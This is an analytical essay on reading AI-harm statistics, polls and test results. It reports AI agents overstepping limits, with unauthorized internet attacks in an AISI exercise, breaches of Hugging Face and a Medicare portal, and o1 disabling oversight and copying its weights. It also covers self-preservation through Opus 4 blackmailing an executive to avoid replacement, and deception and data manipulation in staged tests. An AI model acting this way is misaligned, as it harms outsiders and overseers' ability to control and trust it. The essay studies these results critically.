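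News coverage affects what appears in two public collections that researchers and journalists use to follow trends in AI harm. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly links to news articles, and its editors group the articles by event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to scan the news and to identify and describe incidents. An event that no journalist covers is very unlikely to appear in either collection, while one that hundreds cover is hard to miss and may appear more than once.

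The OECD monitor has two entries dated August 6 for what appears to be the same Meta breach. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) describes changes to another company's systems and classifies them as harm to property. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) states that no damage occurred but still classifies the event as an incident. A September 1 entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), covers the three Anthropic breaches that had been public since July 30. New coverage of Anthropic's response probably prompted this entry.

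These three entries describe four breaches, none of which is known to have happened in August or September. Counting the entries by date would instead give two incidents in August and one in September.

Attention can therefore raise the count of recorded incidents without any change in the agents. After a dramatic breach, editors assign more reporters to AI, the reporters find smaller cases, and the incident collections grow. If a journalist then cites that growth as proof that AI incidents are surging, they are mistaking an effect of the coverage for a rise in incidents. This is an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, and the statistic makes the claim more persuasive than repetition alone would.

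The collections can also contain far too few incidents, since most minor ones never reach a newspaper. The trend they show can be too steep even when the total is too low. They are best used to find out what kinds of harm have occurred. To study frequency, a researcher would at least have to sort the entries by the date of the event, merge duplicates and find out how much people were using the systems involved.

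### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to giving a rate. It describes a single exercise in which agents had to break into simulated computer networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized and that targeted real people or organizations.

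In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its isolated test machine. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

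Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but the rate in a small sample can easily differ from the underlying rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to show that uncertainty, is about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent.

The runs were not independent. AISI reports that the 19 unauthorized actions clustered into a few connected behaviors, mostly from one agent's sustained activity. That agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the range would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%, though the true loss of information could be smaller or larger.

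The 8.2% figure also depends on which models AISI tested most. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The headline figure might have been about 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and would have been about 1% without that model. Neither percentage would describe AI agents in general. The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

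The task probably raised the rate. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended task. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet in this way, either. But AISI found the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to finish properly, so the faulty instructions can't explain every case.

Applying the 8.2% rate to ordinary use would be a serious mistake. It would imply 82,000 attempts to attack or deceive outsiders in a million office tasks. People making spreadsheets with an AI agent don't ask it to break into a network, and the public versions of these models have the filters that AISI had turned off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other settings, and that there is no clear indication of it outside testing.

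AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high as the share of runs with breaches in Anthropic's first review, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, in an exercise where every agent could use the internet, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many tests, most of which may have had no open connection. Someone who wants to know how an agent will behave in a company's accounting department can't rely on either figure and would need to test it there.

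### Why it is rational to update on a breach

Even with all these limits on the count, the breaches should change people's minds. One confirmed case is enough to refute the belief that agents never attack outside systems without being told to. AISI and OpenAI both made claims that don't require knowing how often such behavior occurs. AISI called the behavior it saw "possible, sustained, and new" and thought this alone deserved attention. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot".

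People can use Bayes' rule to work out how far news should change their beliefs. They start with a prior, the probability they gave the feared claim before the news. They then estimate how many times more likely the news would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

In a hypothetical case, a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI agents will cause a disaster that kills more than a million people by the end of 2036. She would have put the chance of a breach like the one at Hugging Face happening by now at 60% if such a disaster is coming, and 40% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Her prior odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives about 0.079, a probability of about 7%.

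Now suppose five developers each report a breach. If she treats the reports as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, which raises them by a factor of 7.6 and her probability to about 29%. This is a large error if all five breaches came from one contractor's mistake. In the extreme case, where the four later reports were certain to follow from the first, she should stay at about 7%. If each later report adds a little evidence, say a ratio of 1.05 because it shows that another developer's model behaves the same way, she should end at about 9%.

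By the same method, if a breach raises her estimate from 5% to 7%, a period in which companies looked for breaches and found none should lower it to about 3.4%, on her assumptions. Someone who becomes more worried after every breach, but never less worried when careful searches find nothing, is not using Bayes' rule. Before July, most companies had not searched carefully, so the lack of reported breaches until then was only weak evidence of safety.

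The likelihood ratio should also differ from one breach to another. In the Irregular tests, developers had told their models to attack a target. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, they had also wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A model that follows its instructions closely could easily attack a real company under those conditions. OpenAI (2026) says its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. These breaches are good evidence that testers made mistakes and that the models can hack, but weaker evidence that models disregard limits.

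The Medicare case is different because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was looking up figures on medicine spending, and when the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got in anyway. It reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". But the harm an incident does is a poor guide to how much people should learn from it. This breach may be better evidence of how agents behave on everyday tasks than the malicious code that ran on 15 systems.

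### From agent behavior to extinction

A breach can greatly change what someone should believe about agents while barely changing what they should believe about extinction. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, each start with a 30% estimate that advanced agents will regularly attack outside systems when they meet an obstacle. Both think the breaches are ten times as likely if this is true as if it is false, so both raise their estimate to 81%.

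Anna and Ben disagree about how closely this behavior is linked to extinction. Anna thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere, or that people would contain such agents. Ben thinks that agents that regularly ignore limits would be very hard to control once they became more capable.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if agents regularly attack outside systems | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of extinction if they don't | 1% | 1% |
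| Overall estimate before the breaches | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Overall estimate after the breaches | 1.8% | 16.4% |

Anna's estimate rises by half a percentage point and Ben's by almost ten. They have seen the same evidence, drawn the same conclusion about agents and done the arithmetic correctly. Ben may find Anna complacent, and she may think he has panicked, but they disagree about the first row. The breaches do little to settle that disagreement, because nothing in them resembled the later steps toward extinction. To persuade Anna, Ben would need evidence that the behavior persists in more capable systems and that people could not stop those systems.

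The calculation assumes that the breaches affect the chance of extinction only through what they show about agents, but they could also change what people do. If the companies respond by fixing their test environments and watching their agents more closely, a breach could leave the world safer than if it hadn't happened. Someone could then reasonably become more pessimistic about the agents while slightly lowering their estimate of the chance of extinction.

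### Near misses in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation safety experts have long faced a similar problem, because the accidents they most want to prevent are too rare for a count to give a reliable estimate of their frequency. They therefore study precursors, events that could have led to an accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979. Its analysts take a real event at a power plant, such as the failure of a backup generator, and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed damage to the reactor core. If that probability is at least 1 in a million, the event counts as a precursor.

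Suppose an event leaves two safeguards in place. The first has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the second has a 1 in 100 chance of failing if the first does. The event therefore had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to core damage. Ten such events at a group of plants over a decade would suggest a rate of about one accident in 5,000 years for that group, even though none had occurred. This method is much better than counting incidents, because it gives a narrow escape more weight than a trivial fault.

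Analysts could do part of this for AI. In the AISI exercise, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A researcher could measure how often maintainers accept such code to estimate the chance that a similar attempt would succeed. Extending the calculation to extinction would be far harder. Nuclear engineers have plans of the plant and long test records for its pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable model of how a software attack would kill everyone.

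Near misses are also useful without any calculation, if people who can act on them hear about them. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system for pilots and others in American aviation to report such mistakes.

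The system's managers warn against using its reports to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Pilots may send more reports after a well-publicized crash, just as AI companies disclosed more breaches after July. But a single report can be enough to get a confusing chart corrected.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The tests resumed, and within days agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis.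 According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited them to events between July 7 and July 13, so their analysis didn't cover the warnings in May.

If companies act on warnings like these, breaches should become rarer, and the 2026 record will overstate how often they happen later. But more capable agents could make breaches more common. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of the kind it saw, but doubts this will remain true as models become stronger.

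## What opinion polls recorded before and after the breaches

Polls from before and after July 2026 ought to show whether the breaches made AI attacks seem more common or a catastrophe more likely, but they are hard to compare because pollsters asked about different things. In the autumn of 2026, one poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while another found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be accurate, because people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high.

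### Five questions about the end of humanity

The earliest of five American polls on the subject ended six weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach. Jain (2026) describes that poll's results for The Argument, an online magazine, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The research firm Public First ran the second poll for Politico, days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures. The other three polls appear in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which covers a survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. The table paraphrases the questions as these sources report them.

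| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
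| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5 | 3,526 registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% yes |
| ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos | October | Adults | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

The polls asked different questions, so their results do not mean that Americans became almost three times as worried between June and September and then calmed down in October. A woman who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could count as worried in one poll and not in another without changing her mind. She would probably tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. She might tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is significant and Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned, and she would have to agree with Reuters that it could happen. Her answer to ABC, which asked whether the risk is high, would depend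 on what she thinks "high" means for an event that kills everyone.

Polls that asked similar questions got similar answers. In Politico's poll, 37% chose one of the top two answers, and in ABC's, 33% said the risk was high. This suggests that most of the spread between 27% and 73% comes from the wording of the questions.

The Reuters/Ipsos statement should be the easiest to agree with, because it says only that AI "could" do this. In October 2026, 62% of voters agreed with it. Far more should have agreed if they had taken "could" literally, since only 10% of respondents to an April 2023 YouGov poll called it impossible for AI to end the human race. Many voters apparently took "could" to mean a chance worth worrying about.

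The ABC poll is some evidence that people don't judge AI risks by severity alone. When respondents rated several possible results of the growth of AI, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater economic inequality. Extinction came last, although it is by far the worst of these outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought everyday harms more likely than existential ones.

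As reported, none of the five questions sets a deadline or a condition, so even "almost certain" could refer to the next decade or the next thousand years. The answers also don't show how large the risk is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds up the Politico answers to get 63% who see at least a moderate risk, but warns against treating majority opinion on this as a good proxy for reality.

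### What "concerned" measures

Since 2023, YouGov has asked people how concerned they are, "if at all", about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Respondents can take this to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think it is, or how much it would matter to them if it happened. On the second reading, almost everyone should answer "very concerned", including people who think it practically impossible.

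Even the first reading mixes severity with probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say she is very concerned, as a parent would be about a 1% chance that the school roof will collapse this year. A 1% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives. A man who thinks extinction is more likely than not, but only in several centuries, can truthfully say he is not very concerned. A newspaper that treats these answers as beliefs about likelihood would wrongly report that she thinks extinction is more likely than he does.

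In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from journalists and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. This one asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, let people say that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed AI alongside eight other dangers. The result hardly changed, with 46% very or somewhat concerned in both polls, so the earlier questions had evidently not frightened people into their answers. But both polls used the word "concerned", so the second could not remove the word's ambiguity.

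The second poll also asked how likely each danger was to wipe out humanity, and its results show that concern and perceived likelihood can differ widely. They were close for AI, with 46% concerned and 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to do so. For an "act of God", 62% thought it likely but only 42% were concerned. Some believers may not fear such an end.

People were also less concerned about the end of humanity in general (43%) than about nuclear weapons ending it (66%). This difference is hard to justify, because humanity is at least as likely to end from any cause as from nuclear weapons, and everyone dies in both cases. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. It also fits the availability heuristic, since a nuclear war is much easier to picture than "the end of the human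 race". People may therefore report more concern when a poll names AI as the cause than when it asks about extinction and leaves them to think of AI themselves.

Age is another reason people with similar expectations can express different levels of concern. Adults under 30 were 17 percentage points more likely than people 65 and over to expect humanity's end within a decade, but 33 points more likely to be concerned about its end. Older people may worry less about something they don't expect to live to see.

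The wording of a question sometimes makes little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. The first contained no arguments, the second mentioned the fears of the pause's supporters, and the third added the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. All three versions asked about the same policy, whereas questions that use "concerned" and "likely" measure different things. To find out how probable people think extinction is, pollsters would do better to ask for a percentage and a date.

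### Rises that began before July

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words, and several questions about AI have been repeated for long enough to be useful. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports earlier answers to a Quinnipiac question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a yearly survey with Bentley University. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) has results back to 2021. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) give answers to a question about AI's effects on society. Ipsos has repeated two questions for Reuters, one about loss of control and one about AI's present impact. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports answers to the second.

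| Answer | Before the breaches became public | Afterwards (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | – |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | – |
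| AI will have negative effects on society (YouGov) | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) | – |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | – | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

Most of the large increases happened before July 2026. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise was complete by March 2026, and YouGov's 13-point rise by June 2025. The Bentley-Gallup rise is slightly less certain to predate the breaches, because the result came out in the same month as the first ones. But Semafor had reported it by July 29, before Anthropic, Meta or Google had disclosed anything, and most of the interviews were probably over before Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. The breaches almost certainly did not cause the increase from 2025 to 2026, which only returned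 opinion to its 2023 level.

The share of Americans who worry about the increased use of AI also rose earlier, from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*.

In YouGov's polls on human extinction from AI, the share of respondents who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% by June 2025, a year before the public knew of any breach. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

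YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Pew found nearly the same change among liberal Democrats on a different question. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. Much of the increase among liberals therefore probably happened before July and was not a response to that summer's events.

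### Whether the breaches moved opinion

Answers to the two questions in the table that were asked both before and after July barely changed. Quinnipiac's figure went from 55% in March to 53% in September. If the September poll had the same 3.3-point margin of error as the March one, the real change could have been between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so a large jump in pessimism about daily life is unlikely.

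The Reuters/Ipsos question about loss of control is closer to the subject of the breaches, and voters answered it in roughly the same way in October 2026 as in August 2025. The polls could detect changes in other opinions, since the share of voters who opposed using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57% over the same period. The agreement about loss of control may go back to 2023, when Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported responses to a similar statement, that AI could threaten civilization.

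People may have learned little from the breaches because they already expected something like them. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found in August 2025 that 67% of respondents thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Someone who already believed this has less reason to change their mind about AI when an agent escapes a test than someone who trusted the companies' safeguards.

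But a flat average does not prove that the breaches had no effect. Pew's overall figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, although Democrats' concern had risen by 10 points and Republicans' had fallen by 10. A breach could likewise alarm some people and leave others more confident that companies find and fix such problems. People could also have raised their estimate of how often agents attack outside systems without changing their views on extinction or their own daily lives. The availability heuristic would most directly affect that estimate, but none of these polls asked about it. ABC's poll came closest, with 73% saying the risk of AI hacking was high, but there is no earlier result for the same question, so nobody can say whether the breaches raised that figure.

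Some polls suggest that negative views of AI rose in September. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society increased from 36% in August to 39% on September 20, the highest since they first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a 3-point margin of error. If the August margin was similar, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls were also taken after the first breaches became public, so the comparison doesn't include opinion from before them.

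Even if opinion did change between August and September, the breaches were not the only possible cause. Coxon had resigned, Hubinger had given his estimate of more than 10%, and Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace of development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of these calls. An executive who asks for a slowdown in his own industry may well worry people more than a breach at a company they have never heard of. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from September 18 to 21, when people had heard about all of these events, so its results can't isolate the effect of the breaches. Politico's poll has the same problem.

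The breaches also mainly concern what AI agents do by themselves, which is not most people's main worry. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share feared that people would use the models to harm others.

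Politics also makes the cause of any change harder to identify. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and by then President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax". A few days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties may have moved apart over those ten weeks, but the two polls were run by different pollsters and asked different questions. The overall figures were almost identical, at 63% and 64%.

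Worry followed different trends in the two parties, but it should have risen in both if vivid news affected everyone in the same way. This suggests that people also take cues from politicians they trust, though liberals and conservatives may simply disagree about what a breach implies for the future.

### How to isolate the effect of a breach

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February and March and again between June 16 and July 19, so a difference between the two polls could not come from different people answering. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years changed from 41.9% to 39.5%, which was not statistically significant. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by about 12 points, so the method could detect a shift in opinion.

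Nearly all of the second round took place before July 16, which makes it a good baseline. If Annenberg had interviewed the same people again in August, after several breaches but before Coxon's resignation, it could have separated the effects of the breaches and the resignation much better than any September poll can. Even then, something else, such as news about jobs or electricity prices, might have changed their views during those weeks.

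A randomized experiment would remove that problem. Researchers could give some people an account of the Hugging Face breach, others Coxon's resignation post or an executive's call for a slowdown, and a control group an unrelated article. Another group could read about the breach along with the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong. Everyone would estimate how many agent tasks in a million end in a break-in, and the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036. They would rate their concern separately. If the breach raised the first estimate, but less so among people who had also read about the uneventful runs, that would be good evidence that people had neglected the denominator, the total number of runs.

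By the autumn of 2026, many people in the control group of such an experiment would already have heard about the breaches, so researchers would mostly be measuring the effect of a reminder. They could reduce this problem by using a new incident on the day it becomes public, or by recruiting people who say they have not followed the news.

These polls were taken too early to show whether any rise lasts. The latest, from October, came about three months after the first disclosure, while sales of flood insurance take years to return to normal after a flood. To find out, pollsters would need to repeat their September and October questions in November and again in 2027. The November answers will also reflect the campaign for the November 3 midterm elections, in which AI has become a significant issue.

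### Calling extinction likely but voting on something else

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put AI in their top two. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely chose other issues. Most of the 6% who chose AI did not think it was likely to end humanity, so they must have had other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

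The headline of Jain's article, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. A voter with a sick child and a rent increase can care about extinction and still name health care and the cost of living. Others may think that no candidate can do anything about AI, or expect extinction so far in the future that this year's election hardly matters to it. Some people who tell a pollster extinction is likely may also be expressing a general dislike of AI, and might give a much lower figure if asked to bet on it.

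Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Some of YouGov's results from April 2026 support this. 46% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Similarly, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect them a lot. Jain's argument also fits the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about extinction were the least effective at mobilizing people.

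People readily support measures when they don't have to give up much in return. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents can support a rule without giving up another priority, but they have to choose between priorities when asked to name their top two issues. Legislators who read only the polls about rules may therefore overestimate how many votes will depend on AI.

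The Argument's poll ended before the breaches became public, so its low figure for AI may be out of date. Jain thinks opinion could change fast once a danger becomes real. He compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The breaches may not have had such an effect, because few voters knew anyone whom an agent had harmed. Repeating the poll's question about voters' top two issues would show whether AI had moved up the list.

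## How fact-checkers separate what a system did from what it might do

In a news story, a result from a staged test can look like something that happened to a real company. Nobody can rate a forecast of catastrophe as true or false before its date has passed, but a fact-checker can examine the evidence that people offer for it. A careful check of a frightening claim about an AI system goes roughly in this order:

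1. Isolate the claim. "ChatGPT lied and tried to save itself" makes two claims about behavior and suggests a motive.
2. Find the primary report, which usually comes from the people who ran the test.
3. State the conditions and the rate: what the testers told the system, what it was able to do, and in what share of runs it did the thing.
4. Separate capability, propensity and real-world harm. A system may be able to do something, rarely do it, and never have hurt anyone by doing it.
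5. Mark where observation ends and forecast begins.

How worrying the result is depends on the test conditions, which a headline seldom has room to explain.

### Whether ChatGPT tried to save itself

In December 2024, claims spread online that researchers had caught o1, a new OpenAI model available in ChatGPT, lying to avoid a shutdown. Tom's Guide ran the headline "OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model will try to escape", which turned a claim about what the model had done into a general rule about what it "will" do if it expects a shutdown.

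Snopes' *AI Models Were Caught Lying to Researchers in Tests*, a summary of reporter Laerke Christensen's fact check, traced the claims to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo found that five of the six models it tested "showed scheming capabilities" in tasks that "incentivize scheming", and that o1 was capable of every kind of scheming in the tests. The claims had a real source, but Apollo had designed the tasks to reward the behavior.

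OpenAI (2024) reported the conditions and rates in the o1 system card, its safety report for the model. Apollo gave o1 a goal and told it to pursue that goal strongly. During the task, o1 came across clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could adopt their goal, openly pursue its own, or pursue its own in secret, which Apollo calls scheming. In other tests, Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly.

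| What o1 did | Told to pursue its goal strongly | Given a goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch off what it believed was its oversight | 5% | Less than 1% |
| Tried to copy its "weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly manipulated data | 19% | 6% |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did none of these things. The card's summary gives percentages without the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether 2% means one run in 50 or 20 in 1,000.

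The most alarming figure in the card is that o1 denied its misconduct or made up an explanation 99% of the time when Apollo questioned it. This figure is easy to misread because Apollo asked only about runs in which o1 had misbehaved. If o1 manipulated data in 19% of 1,000 runs of the data test, there would be 190 cases of manipulation and about 188 false answers, not 990.

The claim about motive is the hardest to support. Apollo could not read o1's full reasoning and relied on short summaries it had the model write. A model told to pursue a goal above all else also has a reason to avoid replacement even if it has no wish to survive, since it can't pursue the goal once it is gone.

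Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* shows how a reporter can mislead readers with accurate numbers. The original story gave the 5% and 2% figures without explaining that Apollo had told o1 to pursue its goal at all costs in those runs. On December 6, the author added the instructions and the much lower rates found without those instructions, and apologized for the omission. He kept the original text and marked the additions so readers can see what changed, but the headline still doesn't mention the test conditions.

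He also reported Apollo's explanation that it had tested capability, not propensity. The 5% does describe o1's propensity in Apollo's staged setting, but it can't be treated as the rate in ordinary use.

After the correction, he still thought the result was important. Apollo had never told o1 to escape or evade oversight, and he thought it almost certain that some person or company would give a model instructions like Apollo's. That is a sensible reason to take the tests seriously, but it is a prediction about users, and few people tell an office assistant that nothing matters except its goal. He went too far when he said the tests demonstrated that an AI system "will" resist oversight that conflicts with its goal, because o1 did not try to switch off its oversight in 95% of the runs where it could have.

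OpenAI had looked for deception under more ordinary conditions too. It ran an automatic monitor on about 102,000 responses by o1-preview, an earlier version, to artificial prompts like those ChatGPT users write. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive, many of them for things like invented references. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The monitor was a language model and made mistakes, so 0.17% is only approximate. Still, these prompts are much closer to ordinary ChatGPT use than Apollo's tests are.

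Apollo thought o1's scheming was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, because o1 was not good enough at acting on its own. OpenAI called this a subjective belief and noted that the tests were not designed to assess the risk directly. Snopes told readers in its headline that it was "Not Time to Worry Just Yet". That is a judgment about the future that the tests alone couldn't establish, though it may have been good advice in 2024.

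A corrected claim would be longer and less exciting: "In staged tests in 2024, o1 tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights in 2% of runs, after researchers told it to pursue a goal at all costs and it read that it would be replaced. It never did so in tests without that instruction."

### The blackmail test and its 96%

The next famous case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, explained that the test was "fictional and highly contrived", but someone who saw only the headline could have thought the engineer and the affair were real.

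A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent that managed a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model with one that had opposing goals. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

The researchers got that number after repeatedly revising the scenario to make misbehavior by two Claude models more likely and removing the models' other options. The models could not reach anyone able to overrule the executive, for example, and other employees had apparently already tried to change his mind. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models "into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more options.

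Small changes to the scenario changed the rate a great deal:

| Conditions | Opus 4's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Threat of replacement, and Opus 4 concluded that the situation was real | 55.1% |
| Threat of replacement, and Opus 4 concluded that it was a test | 6.5% |
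| No conflict and no threat | 0% |

In the last row, where the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, although the compromising emails were still there. This comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion that these pressures caused the blackmail. Without it, a skeptic could argue that the models would exploit any secret they found.

The 55.1% and 6.5% figures come from 500 runs in which the researchers told Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. In 64.8% of the runs, it concluded that it was. If what it wrote reflected what it believed, the model behaved worse when it thought the consequences were real, and tests could understate the problem. But the researchers warned that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions.

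If the runs are independent, blackmail in 96 out of 100 puts the rate for that exact scenario between about 90% and 98%, with 95% confidence. More runs of the same scenario would narrow this range but wouldn't show how often blackmail occurs in practice. That also depends on how often agents end up in such a position, which the test doesn't measure. If agents face this situation in one email task in 10 million, a 96% rate would mean about one case of blackmail in every 10.4 million tasks. If they face it in one task in 1,000, there would be about one case in every 1,040.

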